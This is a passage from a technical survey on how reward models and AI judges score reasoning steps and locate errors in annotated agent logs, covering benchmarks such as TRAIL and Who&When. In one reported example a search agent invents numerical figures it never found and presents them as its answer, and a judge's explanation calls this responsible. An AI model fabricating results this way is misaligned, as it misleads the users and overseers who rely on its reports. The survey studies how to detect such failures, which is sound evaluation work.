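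A variant called *weighted voting* adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, give an example about a robot crossing a hallway. The wrong answer, 36 metres, came up in 139 solutions and the right answer, 10 metres, in 99, so a plain majority vote would choose 36 metres. Weighted voting chose 10 metres because its scores added up to 23.7, compared with 11.3 for 36 metres.

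Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but weighted voting also depends on their sizes. With the same vote counts, suppose each right solution has five steps scoring 0.9, while each wrong one has three steps scoring 0.9 and two scoring 0.3.

| Rule | Score of a right solution | Score of a wrong solution | Total for 10 metres | Total for 36 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.66 | 89 | 92 |
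| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.30 | 89 | 42 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.07 | 58 | 9 |

Best-of-N would choose the right answer under all three rules. Weighted voting would choose the wrong answer under the mean, because the wrong solutions outnumber the right ones and the gap between their scores is too small to make up for it.

### Early comparisons

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, trained its reward model on human judgments of individual steps, which were later released as the PRM800K dataset. According to Sun and colleagues, the paper found that the minimum and the product of the step scores performed about equally well.

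Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd*, also from 2023, generated labels automatically. A second model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on whether those continuations reach the known answer. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed, some versions label the step 3/8, its estimated chance of success, while others label it correct because at least one continuation succeeded.

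These labels measure whether the second model can still solve the problem from that point. This can differ from whether the step is right, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a valid step. When Ding and colleagues checked such labels against human annotations, the labels for 52 to 56 percent of the solutions put the first error in the wrong place or were wrong about whether the solution contained one.

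Sun and colleagues compared seven rules on both kinds of label. The rules were the minimum, maximum, product, mean and last-step score, plus two averages based on odds. They trained solution-writing models and reward models with 7 and 34 billion parameters on easier competition problems, then tested them on 500 problems of all difficulties. The product generally worked well for weighted voting, and the minimum generally worked well for best-of-N.

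They don't explain why the best rule differed, but the product's penalty on long solutions may be part of the reason. Best-of-N picks the single highest-scoring solution, so a short one can win partly because it is short. In a vote, that advantage matters less if short solutions are spread across different answers.

The last-step score did poorly with reward models trained on PRM800K's human labels. It did much better with models trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, or on a mixture of human step labels and final outcomes.

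### Correctness scores and success forecasts

The last-step result makes sense if the two kinds of training produce scores with different meanings. Suppose a solution goes wrong at step 3 and adds two numbers correctly at step 5. If the score estimates whether each step is correct, step 5 deserves a high score, and only a rule that also uses step 3's score can catch the error. If the score estimates whether the whole solution will succeed, the score at step 5 should already reflect the earlier error.

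The mean also behaves differently with the two kinds of score. Averaging correctness scores dilutes a single error, whereas averaging forecasts combines repeated estimates of the same outcome. This can reduce noise, although the early estimates are based on less of the solution. *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages forecasts. It labels every training step with the solution's final outcome, then uses the mean step score to choose among solutions.

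The last-step rule has another problem when the scoring model is trained on PRM800K. The dataset's annotators stopped at the first error, so the model has no labelled examples of the steps that follow an error, and its score for the last step of a flawed solution is partly extrapolated.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, used the last-step score to select among solutions that six language models wrote for 500 problems. Averaged over pools of 8 to 128 solutions, a reward model trained on human step labels reached 69.1 percent accuracy, and one trained on final outcomes reached 73.9 percent. A single attempt averaged 64.4 percent. For one of the six language models, the reward model trained on human labels reached 46.0 percent, below the 51.6 percent from a single attempt. The outcome-trained model reached 62.4 percent on the same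 solutions.

This fits the explanation, but the two reward models also learned from different solutions. Gan and colleagues did not report results for the minimum or product of the same step scores, so the experiment can't show whether another rule would have improved the human-labelled model's results.

Their own reward model builds the combination into the score. At each step it estimates the chance xₜ that a valid solution breaks and the chance rₜ that a broken one gets repaired. The probability vₜ that the solution is valid after step t is then:

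vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − xₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)rₜ

The calculation starts at v₀ = 1. If errors cannot be repaired, every rₜ is zero and the last value is the product of all the (1 − xₜ) terms, which is the product rule.

In the headphone run, the agent mistyped the order number at step 5 and corrected it at step 6. If the break chance is 0.9 at step 5, the repair chance is 0.95 at step 6 and there are no other breaks, the probability of validity drops to 0.1 at step 5 and recovers to 0.955 at step 6. Without repair, it would stay at 0.1 for the rest of the run.

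Repair made little difference to selection on maths problems. When Gan and colleagues set the repair chance to zero in both training and testing, best-of-N accuracy fell from 74.4 to 73.6 percent. Accuracy fell more, from 72.2 to 68.9 percent, when the reward model guided the search for a solution step by step.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Ding and colleagues compared the minimum with the last-step score for two reward models. They trained both on labels from sampled continuations, after correcting some of the label errors. SCAN-Base used labels from one small model, and SCAN-Pro added labels from two larger ones. The table shows accuracy when choosing among eight solutions, averaged over the four sets of problems.

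| Reward model | Minimum | Last step | Minimum, weighted voting | Last step, weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-Base | 69.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| SCAN-Pro | 70.1% | 68.9% | 70.2% | 69.3% |

If these scores only forecast success, the last-step score should have worked best. It was barely ahead for SCAN-Base and behind for SCAN-Pro. Most of SCAN-Pro's gap came from the olympiad problems, where selecting by the minimum score reached 47.7 percent and selecting by the last-step score reached 44.2 percent.

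One reason may be that the corrected labels are no longer pure forecasts of success. For steps near the first apparent error, Ding and colleagues divide the share of successful continuations by the model's usual success rate on the problem and cap the result at 1. If the model normally solves a problem 20 percent of the time and still does so after a given step, the label is 1, even though the chance of success is low. The label therefore depends on whether the steps so far have reduced the chance of success, which is closer to judging whether they are correct.

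*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compares the last-step score with the product. It trains a reward model without labels, using the probabilities that the underlying language model gives to each step being correct or incorrect. These are the reward model's accuracies when choosing among eight solutions, averaged over three problem sets.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Last step | Product |
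|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 42.1% | 42.1% |

The two rules were nearly tied, even though Gadetsky and colleagues define their scores as judgments of step correctness. This is probably because their prompt tells the model to treat every step after an error as incorrect too, so the last score should reflect whether the whole solution is free of errors. A developer who wants to use a judge's last-step score could give the judge the same instruction.

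Wang and colleagues compared the geometric mean with four less common rules for scoring solutions to visual maths problems. The first-error rule scores a solution by how far it gets before its first bad step. The share rule uses the proportion of good steps, and the streak rule rewards runs of good steps. The late-weighted mean gives later steps more weight. The table shows accuracy with eight solutions per problem, for models of three sizes that wrote the solutions.

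| Rule | 8B | 26B | 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no selection | 32.8% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| Geometric mean | 41.7% | 46.8% | 55.2% |
| First error | 41.3% | 46.3% | 54.7% |
| Share of good steps | 41.0% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| Streak | 40.7% | 45.4% | 54.0% |
| Late-weighted mean | 39.5% | 44.0% | 52.5% |

The order was the same at all three sizes. The late-weighted mean came last, which makes sense if an early misreading of the picture can ruin a solution whose later steps look fine. But the comparison somewhat favours the geometric mean. Wang and colleagues shrink the scores of steps that rely on doubtful readings of the picture, which cannot affect the first-error, share and streak rules because they use only the sign of each score. The experiment did not include the minimum, the product or the ordinary mean.

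Across these studies, changing the rule usually changed accuracy by less than 3 points. This is only weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter, because selection tests often fail to separate reward models too. When Gadetsky and colleagues used ten reward models to choose among the same kind of solutions, all ten scored between 60.0 and 60.8 percent, with a ceiling of 69.1 percent.

The rules are also harder to tell apart on short solutions, where one bad step clearly lowers every score. With four steps, one scoring 0.1 and the others 0.95, the mean is 0.74, the geometric mean 0.54 and the minimum 0.10, all well below the 0.95 of a clean solution. With fifty steps, as calculated earlier, both means would barely drop.

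### From choosing a solution to passing a run

None of these comparisons used agent runs. The closest evidence from agents comes from Naagarajan and Streif, who found that scoring a run by its single worst step worked well when the run was dominated by one moment of giving up. They were detecting failed runs rather than choosing among attempts at the same task.

Selection also tolerates more scoring errors than a pass-or-fail gate. If four of eight solutions are correct, the reward model can rank three of them at the bottom and still select a correct solution, as long as it ranks the other one first. A gate that rejected those three would have a false-fail rate of 75 percent on that problem.

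Ding and colleagues' tests of two reward models on olympiad problems show how large the difference can be. SCAN-Pro and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B were equally good at choosing among eight solutions. In a separate test, the models had to find the first error in a solution or report that there was none.

| Reward model | Accuracy at choosing among eight | Flawed solutions with the first error found | Correct solutions passed |
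|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-Pro | 47.7% | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 55.7% | 85.5% |

If used as a gate, SCAN-Pro would have rejected 52 percent of the correct solutions, and the Qwen model 14.5 percent. The second test used solutions from other language models, which may explain some of the difference. With a more lenient cutoff, SCAN-Pro would pass more correct solutions but probably find even fewer errors.

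A gate also needs one cutoff that works across tasks. In selection, all the attempts are at the same problem, so it does no harm if that problem lowers every score. Ding and colleagues describe an olympiad problem on which only one of eight solutions was right, and a correct step in that solution scored 0.67. The solution could still have ranked first among the eight, but a gate that required a minimum of 0.7 would have rejected it. A single cutoff is especially likely to fail with success forecasts, because they are meant to be lower on harder tasks.

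Selection experiments usually count only final answers, so a rule gets no credit for rejecting a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. How an agent completes a task often matters too. If an agent pays the correct refund without checking the customer's identity, a test based only on the refund would count the run as a success.

Agents' errors may also differ. In a sample of 60 flawed solutions, Ding and colleagues found that their reward model caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. Skipping a required check or misreading a policy is more like a logical or conceptual error.

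Even in mathematics, reward models can perform poorly on long reasoning. Yu and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write 32 long solutions to each of 260 competition problems. Choosing the most common answer gave an average accuracy of 54.2 percent, and six of the seven existing reward models they tested did worse. The weakest, Math-Shepherd's, reached 46.7 percent, about the same as choosing at random. Their own model reached 58.8 percent using the mean score, but they changed both the training and the scoring model, so the gain can't be attributed to the mean.

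Weighted voting is harder to use with agents because many runs don't end in a short answer. Two coding agents can fix the same bug with different edits, so a developer would first need a way to decide which results count as the same.

Once a judge has scored the steps, testing the rules on agent runs would take little extra work. A developer could collect eight runs for each of many tasks with known outcomes, save the step scores and apply every rule to them. The developer could use the same scores to measure how accurately each rule chooses among attempts, and its false-pass and false-fail rates at one cutoff for all tasks. The sample should include long runs and runs in which the agent corrected a mistake, since short maths solutions test those cases least.

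## Annotated agent logs: finding every error, one logged step at a time

Agent runs often contain several errors. To test whether a judge can find them all, researchers need logs in which people have already marked the errors. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) provides 148 such logs, containing 1,987 spans and 841 marked errors.

In most of the logs, a manager agent and a search agent look up answers to hard questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. In the other 31, a coding agent works on real software bugs from SWE-bench. Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors. For each error, annotators recorded the span where it occurred, its category, the evidence for it and its impact (low, medium or high).

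Marking a log took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours. In the logs used to measure agreement, reviewers changed 5 to 6 percent of the spans, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But reviewers probably change fewer labels than they would dispute if they had first labelled the log themselves.

Eight models then read the full logs and tried to name the category and span of every error. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18 percent on the GAIA logs and 5 percent on the coding logs when both category and span had to be right. Scores for finding the span fell as logs got longer, with a correlation of −0.38. The coding logs averaged about 617,000 tokens, and three models had context windows too small for that set.

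### Checking each span and the run as a whole

Madvil and colleagues' framework checks both the individual calls in these logs and each agent's spans as a group. It applies the four checks described earlier to each model call, and for each tool call it checks whether the call did its job and whether it returned an error. For an agent's spans together, it checks whether the agent kept to its plan, whether its tool calls covered the goal, whether it wasted calls and whether its final output was complete.

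By default, the framework combines the span verdicts with the any-failure rule, but developers can choose the threshold, filtered or all-must-fail rule instead.

Madvil and colleagues use one GAIA run to show why they need both directions. The agent had to get two airflow figures from a YouTube video, but it never found them and answered with invented numbers. Annotators marked four problems.

| Problem | Span-level checks | Run-level checks |
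|---|---|---|
| The searches retrieved nothing relevant | Missed | Found |
| The agent kept repeating calls that failed | Missed | Found |
| The agent sent malformed arguments to a page-scrolling tool | Found | Missed |
| The agent invented the answer | Found | Found |

A repeated call looks like any other failed call to a judge that can't see the earlier steps. Malformed arguments are obvious in the call itself but easy to miss when a judge reviews the agent's overall behaviour.

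The span-level result for the invented answer is weaker than the table suggests. The final span scored 2 out of 5 for reasoning, but the explanation printed with that score in the full log describes the figures as correct. Another explanation credits the agent with "responsibly" giving approximate values. A developer who read only these explanations might accept the answer. The run-level check, which had access to the tool results, identified the answer as fabricated in its explanation.

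### Results with the same model

Madvil and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 both inside the framework and as a whole-transcript judge. The category scores in the table are F1 scores, so both missed and wrong categories lower them.

| What the judge had to get right | GAIA, whole transcript | GAIA, framework | SWE-bench, whole transcript | SWE-bench, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span | 0.292 | 0.823 | 0.070 | 0.860 |
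| Category | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.698 |
| Both | 0.146 | 0.616 | 0.014 | 0.638 |

Some logs did not fit in the whole-transcript judges' context windows.

| Model | GAIA logs too long | SWE-bench logs too long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.5% | 29.0% |

On SWE-bench, these percentages amount to seven to nine logs out of 31. Madvil and colleagues excluded those logs from the whole-transcript results, so overflow does not explain the low scores. GPT-5.4 did badly on logs it could read in full. The framework processed every log.

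They conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model's capability. They work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### Does the method matter more than the model?

Madvil and colleagues define the span score as the share of flagged spans that match a marked error, which does not count missed errors. A judge that flags one span correctly and misses nine others scores 1.0. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) defines TRAIL's span score as the share of marked spans that the judge finds, which ignores false alarms. Both groups say they follow TRAIL, so the older scores that Madvil and colleagues quote for comparison may not measure the same thing as their own. The comparison between the two uses of GPT-5.4 avoids this problem, provided Madvil and colleagues scored both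 the same way.

Under Madvil and colleagues' definition, a judge that flagged spans at random would score about 39 percent on GAIA and 19 percent on SWE-bench, because those are the shares of spans with a marked error. GPT-5.4 scored 29 and 7 percent when it read whole logs. It may have detected many errors but attached them to the wrong spans, for instance by copying the wrong identifier out of a very long log. Its category scores fit this explanation, since they were much closer to the framework's. In the span-level checks, a program tracks which span the judge is reading, so the judge cannot make that mistake. Part of the gain may therefore come from attaching errors to the right spans. That helps a developer who wants to find the error more than one who only needs to know whether the run failed.

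The two methods also differ in several ways. The framework asks several specific questions about each span, adds the run-level checks and uses another model to translate its findings into TRAIL's categories. The whole-transcript judge received TRAIL's category list directly, which Madvil and colleagues regard as an advantage for that judge. A cleaner test would give a whole-transcript judge the framework's questions and use the same translation model.

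Agent GPA, a system from the data company Snowflake, comes close to that test. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used specialised judges that each read the whole log, with repeated messages removed, and looked for one kind of problem, such as departing from the plan or calling a tool incorrectly. It tested the judges on 59 GAIA logs with 281 marked errors.

| Judge | Errors found | Errors matched to the right span |
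|---|---|---|
| TRAIL's judge | 151 (54%) | 87 (31%) |
| TRAIL's judge, with a description of the agent system | 154 (55%) | 138 (49%) |
| Agent GPA's judges together | 267 (95%) | 241 (86%) |

So a judging system can locate far more errors without splitting the transcript. Even a description of how the agents worked together raised the share of errors matched to the right span by 18 percentage points. However, Jia and colleagues had refined their prompts on the other half of the GAIA logs and included examples from those logs. The percentages are also not directly comparable with Madvil and colleagues' scores, because people decided whether each judge had found an error.

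More recently, Sanayei and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, compared their system, Sauron, with TRAIL's single-pass judge. Sauron searches the log with small queries and checks each claim against its source. They ran both systems with two versions of GPT-5.6. The scores measure how well each system found the marked spans.

| Model | GAIA, single pass | GAIA, Sauron | SWE-bench, single pass | SWE-bench, Sauron |
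|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Changing the method raised the scores by 0.18 to 0.40, while replacing Terra with the more expensive Sol in the single-pass judge added at most 0.07. Sauron with Terra cost $202, about half the $405 for the single-pass judge with Sol. This supports Madvil and colleagues' view that the method matters a great deal, though Sauron does not judge span by span.

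Accuracy also depends on the model. In Deshpande and colleagues' tests, models using the same single-pass method scored from 0 to 55 percent at finding the right span on GAIA. OpenAI's o3 scored 33 percent at its lowest reasoning setting and 54 percent at its highest. In Naagarajan and Streif's audit of TRAIL, a GPT-4o judge given a few details of each step never identified the exact target step.

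A more elaborate method does not always help much either. *AgentCompass* (Kartik, Sapra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the evaluation company FutureAGI that plans which spans to examine, analyses them and draws on a memory of earlier runs. It scored 0.657 at locating errors on GAIA, compared with 0.546 for Gemini 2.5 Pro reading whole logs. On SWE-bench the scores were almost equal, at 0.250 and 0.238. The system used FutureAGI's own model, so even the GAIA gain may not come from the method.

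Together, the results are good evidence that a capable model locates more errors with a well-designed procedure than with one general prompt. They do not isolate the effect of judging each span separately.

### Problems with the marked errors

Inconsistent labels limit how informative any of these scores can be. Madvil and colleagues describe a run in which the agent sent malformed arguments to the page-scrolling tool in four consecutive steps. Annotators blamed the tool call in two steps and, in the other two, the model call that produced the arguments. A judge that always blamed the model call would match only two of the four labels. A judge that flagged both calls every time would match all four, but half of its eight flags would count as false alarms.

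Some categories overlap. When one agent skipped a planned search and answered from memory, annotators marked the same span as both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance".

Other labels are wrong. In one case, an annotator wrote that an agent had wasted effort by repeating a search with empty input. The log contains two different queries, both with real search terms. The agent had simplified the second after a message advised it to be less specific. A judge that correctly accepted this step would lose credit for missing the labeled error.

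Judges can also lose points for reporting real errors that annotators missed. Kartik and colleagues say this happened to AgentCompass, but they built the system and were assessing its apparent mistakes themselves.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a newer test set with stricter rules for choosing examples. From 1,890 research-agent runs that contained errors, it keeps 1,000 in which the error had clear boundaries and the log contained the evidence for it. Each run also had to include enough harmless behaviour, such as failed searches and tentative guesses, to make the error hard to find. The labels should be more consistent than TRAIL's, but the test leaves out ambiguous errors that judges will meet in practice. Because every run contains an error, the test also can't measure how often a judge fails an error-free run.

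### Asking people to review the judge's flags

Pisupati and colleagues had people review only what judges had flagged, which avoided the work of marking every error. Their dataset, Counsel, covers 225 customer-support and data-science runs. The judges assessed each step using only the history before it, but the reviewers could see the full run. The reviewers sorted 1,131 flags into three groups.

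| Judge | Flags | Right step, sound explanation | Right step, poor explanation | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All three | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Pisupati and colleagues' headline figures for the strongest judge are slightly higher than these pooled counts, at about 88 percent for the right step and 65 percent for a sound explanation. Three reviewers independently labelled an initial batch of 15 runs, and their agreement was good (0.78, where 1 is perfect).

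More reasoning cut the GPT-OSS judge's share of mistaken flags from 41 to 16 percent and raised the number of flags with sound explanations from 157 to 250. The model and its view of the run stayed the same.

Qwen3 probably missed many more errors than the high-effort judge. Its percentages are slightly better, but it produced only 148 flags with sound explanations, against 250 for the high-effort judge. The reviewers did not look for errors that no judge had flagged, so Counsel doesn't measure how many errors all three judges missed.

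Agent GPA's results have the opposite gap. Jia and colleagues report a precision for each specialised judge, such as 88 percent for the one that checks tool calls. These figures match a calculation over only the 281 marked errors, which leaves out flags on correct steps and counts a "false positive" only when a judge flags a real error that people had assigned to a different judge. The system's 95 percent detection rate could therefore come with few false alarms or many.

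### When a correctly flagged error should not fail the run

Even a perfect span-level judge would fail many good runs under the any-failure rule. Madvil and colleagues, who use this rule by default, raise the objection themselves. In one of their examples, an agent left out a closing tag at the end of its plan, and both the annotators and the framework flagged the omission in one of the run's eleven spans. The any-failure rule would reject this run, but the annotators gave it an overall score of 5 out of 5 because the missing tag did no harm.

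Annotators marked errors in 144 of the 148 runs, so applying the any-failure rule to the human labels would fail 97 percent of all runs. Madvil and colleagues found that 44 of the runs with marked errors had an overall score of at least 3.5. If that score counts as good, there are at most 48 good runs, these 44 and the four without marked errors, and the rule would fail at least 92 percent of them. A real judge would also add false alarms, which become more likely as runs get longer.

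Madvil and colleagues suggest *severity weighting* as a possible solution but leave it for future work. In a simple version, each error i gets a weight wᵢ according to its severity, and the run fails if the total reaches a limit T:

fail if Σ wᵢ ≥ T

Suppose low-, medium- and high-impact errors have weights of 1, 3 and 10, and a run fails when its total reaches 10. One invented answer would fail the run, but so would ten missing tags, so this version can still penalise long runs for trivial slips. A developer could avoid that by failing only runs that contain a high-impact error, but then a run could pass with any number of medium-impact errors.

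Severity weighting also reduces the effect of missed errors on the score, because judges miss minor errors more often than serious ones. In Jia and colleagues' test, TRAIL's judge with the added description found 79 percent of high-impact errors but only 23 percent of low-impact ones. Agent GPA's judges found all 129 high-impact errors and 81 percent of the low-impact ones.

The difficulty is deciding how severe an error is. The framework's existing scores would be a poor guide. In the airflow run, a failed attempt to scroll down a page scored 1 out of 5, worse than the invented answer, which scored 2. Human ratings vary too. Annotators rated the repeated malformed calls described above as medium impact in steps 4 and 5 but low impact in step 6.

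Severity also depends on what happens later. A missing tag is harmless if nothing uses it, but it could ruin a run if another program needs the tag to find the end of the plan. A judge that sees only the span with the missing tag cannot tell which case applies. Madvil and colleagues also propose counting only errors that affected the outcome, which would require seeing the later steps too. A second judge could read the flagged errors together with the later steps and the final result, then decide which ones mattered. TRAIL would be a reasonable dataset for testing this, since it includes impact ratings for individual errors and overall scores for runs.

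## Annotated failures: finding the step that decided the outcome

TRAIL's annotators tried to mark every error in a run. A developer with limited time may only want to know which error to fix first. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset for that question from 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run has a label for one decisive step and for the agent that took it. Of these runs, 126 come from teams assembled by an algorithm and average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from hand-built teams and average about 52.

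### Four steps that could take the blame

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable flight to Porto, and the agent books a non-refundable one. Four steps stand out in the log.

- At step 3, the agent types "Proto", finds no flights and corrects the spelling. This is the first error.
- At step 6, it misreads the fare table and picks a non-refundable fare.
- At step 9, it submits the payment form too early and gets a page of error messages, then reloads the form. This is the most visible error.
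- At step 11, the checkout page lists the fare as non-refundable, and the agent pays. This is the last chance to recover.

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. The agent recovered from its errors at steps 3 and 9, so correcting them would not change the outcome. Correcting either step 6 or step 11 would save the booking, and step 6 is decisive because it comes first.

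Naagarajan and Streif use the same term for a different step, the one after which success is no longer possible. That would be step 11, when the agent paid, since it could still have chosen another fare until then. A judge that applies one definition will score badly against labels based on the other, even if its analysis of the run is correct.

### Three search procedures

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a judge to find the decisive step. The *all-at-once* method gives the judge the task and the whole log, and asks it to name the agent and the step in a single call.

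The *step-by-step* method shows the judge a growing part of the log:

1. Show steps 1 to t, starting with t = 1.
2. Ask whether step t contains an error that could make the task fail.
3. If the answer is yes, return step t and stop. Otherwise, add the next step and ask again.

*Binary search* discards half of the log at a time:

1. Show the current segment, starting with the whole log.
2. Ask which half contains the decisive error.
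3. Keep that half and repeat until one step is left.

For a log of 100 steps with 500 tokens each, leaving out the instructions, the costs are:

| Procedure | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 50,000 |
| Binary search | 7 | about 100,000 |
| Step by step, stopping at step 50 | 50 | 637,500 |
| Step by step, reaching the end | 100 | 2,525,000 |

In practice, the step-by-step method rarely uses as many tokens as reading every prefix would. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (2025) reports about 88,000 tokens per long Who&When log, about five times the 17,000 for the all-at-once method. Reading every prefix of a 52-step log would take about 26 times as many tokens as reading it once, so the judge must often have stopped well before the end.

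Stopping early saves tokens, but it also means that one false alarm ends the search. The judge returns the wrong step and never reads the real error. Suppose it wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless steps, catches the decisive one 90 percent of the time, and makes its errors independently. If the decisive step is number k, the chance of returning it is:

0.9 × 0.98^(k−1)

That is 75 percent for step 10, 33 percent for step 50 and 15 percent for step 90. A developer could have the judge continue to the end and then pick the most serious flag, which would take all 100 calls.

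The method can also stop at a real error that the agent is about to fix, such as the typo at step 3 of the flight run.

Binary search needs seven correct answers in a row to find the decisive step in a 100-step log. If each answer is right 90 percent of the time, the search succeeds in 48 percent of logs. The first question covers the most text, and a wrong answer there permanently discards the decisive step. When judging later segments, the judge may also lack instructions that were in the discarded half.

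### Accuracy by method and log length

In Zhang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, the all-at-once method was best at identifying the agent and the step-by-step method was best at identifying the step, with binary search in between. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added three later methods. The table shows the average share of logs in which each method found the exact step and its approximate cost per log.

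| Method | Short logs | Long logs | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 20.8% | 3.7% | 6,000 | 15 |
| Step by step | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9,000 | 61 |
| Binary search | 25.1% | 8.3% | 12,000 | 25 |
| A2P | 21.0% | 8.3% | 6,000 | 15 |
| ECHO | 32.3% | 16.7% | 12,000 | 31 |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% | 32,000 | 300 |

A2P stands for "abduct, act, predict". In one prompt, the judge infers why the agent acted as it did, proposes a correction and predicts whether the run would then have succeeded. On the short logs, A2P did no better than asking the judge directly which step decided the outcome.

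ECHO gives the judge the log in layers, with less detail for steps further from the one being examined. Several judges with different perspectives then vote. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, which introduced the method, reports that it identifies the right agent in about 68 percent of logs and the exact step in 27 to 28 percent. The layered context alone found the step in 17 to 19 percent, so the parts added to it account for much of the step accuracy. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild ECHO from its description, which may be why their figure for long logs is lower.

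DCFA, the paper's own method, first lists every minor fault in the log, then draws a graph of which steps depend on which. An arrow runs from step p to a later step q if the judge rates p as both necessary and sufficient for q. The judge then uses the graph and the full log to propose a decisive step. A second stage follows the arrows backwards and forwards from that step and estimates how much correcting each neighbouring step would improve the final answer.

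The first stage accounts for most of DCFA's gain. Alone, it averaged 30.1 percent across the two sets of logs and took 32 seconds. Adding the second stage raised the average to 32.7 percent but increased the runtime to 300 seconds. DCFA also uses the correct answer to the task, which a developer may not have for runs outside a test.

Other methods change the judge's training or what it reads. *AgenTracer* introduced an 8-billion-parameter model trained to find decisive steps. Its training labels came from replaying failed runs with corrections and from programmatically planting faults in runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the training started from Qwen3-8B and used about 2,500 failed runs. AgentRx (Barke et al., 2026) checks each step against explicit constraints, then gives a judge the list of violations. *SAFARI* gives the judge tools to read and search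 parts of logs that exceed its context window.

Newer models do much better even without a special method. Zheng and colleagues report these results for five commercial models from 2026, apparently obtained with the step-by-step procedure.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
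| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

All five newer models found the step in long logs more often than DCFA did with any of its six models, the best of which reached 24 percent. But the long logs in this small sample average 29 steps instead of 52, so the comparison probably overstates the newer models' advantage. Nobody seems to have published results for DCFA with the newer models.

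### Information that the answers leave out

A model's internal activity may distinguish the decisive step in a log even when the model names a different one. Zheng and colleagues tested this on seven small open models. For each model, they trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, to tell labelled steps from the rest using the model's internal activity at the end of each step. For a new log, the probe scores every step and picks the one with the highest score.

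With Qwen 7B, the best prompting method found the step in 14 percent of short logs, and the probe found it in 48 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models hold information that their answers don't express. To bring it out, they tried a method they call *grafting*, which uses the parts of the model that attend most to the labelled step to adjust the parts that produce the answer. This raised the accuracy of Qwen 7B's answers to 30 percent on short logs, but only from 7 to 11 percent on long ones.

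The probes had an advantage over prompting because they learned from labelled logs in the same dataset, and could have picked up patterns such as where in a log the labels tend to fall. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the second step is right in 26 percent of the short logs. The probes scored 37 to 48 percent on those logs, which is well above 26 percent, but their lead over prompting is larger. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found only limited separation between decisive and other steps in models' raw internal activity, and trained another model to increase it.

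### Always naming the last step

On some datasets, always naming the last step as the decisive one, without reading the run, can beat every judge. Naagarajan and Streif collected failed runs by customer-service agents and tried this rule on them. It was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time in three groups of runs, but only 15 and 41 percent of the time in two others.

The difference comes largely from how they labelled the runs. They replayed each run's changes to the shop's database to find the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 had such a step. In the other 530, the agent left something undone, often by handing the customer over to a human. These failures are called *omissions*, and by convention the label goes to the step where the agent gave up, usually the last.

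A judge that hasn't been told this convention often picks a different step. In 32 of the longer runs, GPT-4o picked one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step only 6 times. When Naagarajan and Streif told a 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 percent in one group and from 5 to 31 percent in another. Most of its apparent errors in the first group therefore came from using a different definition. Always naming the last step was still more accurate in both groups.

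Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's *positional lift* instead of its raw accuracy:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule

The position-only rules always name the first, middle or last step. The best rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, so that it isn't scored on the runs used to choose it, and the results are averaged over many splits. The Mistral judge that scored 85 percent has a lift of about −3 points, because the last-step rule scored 88 percent.

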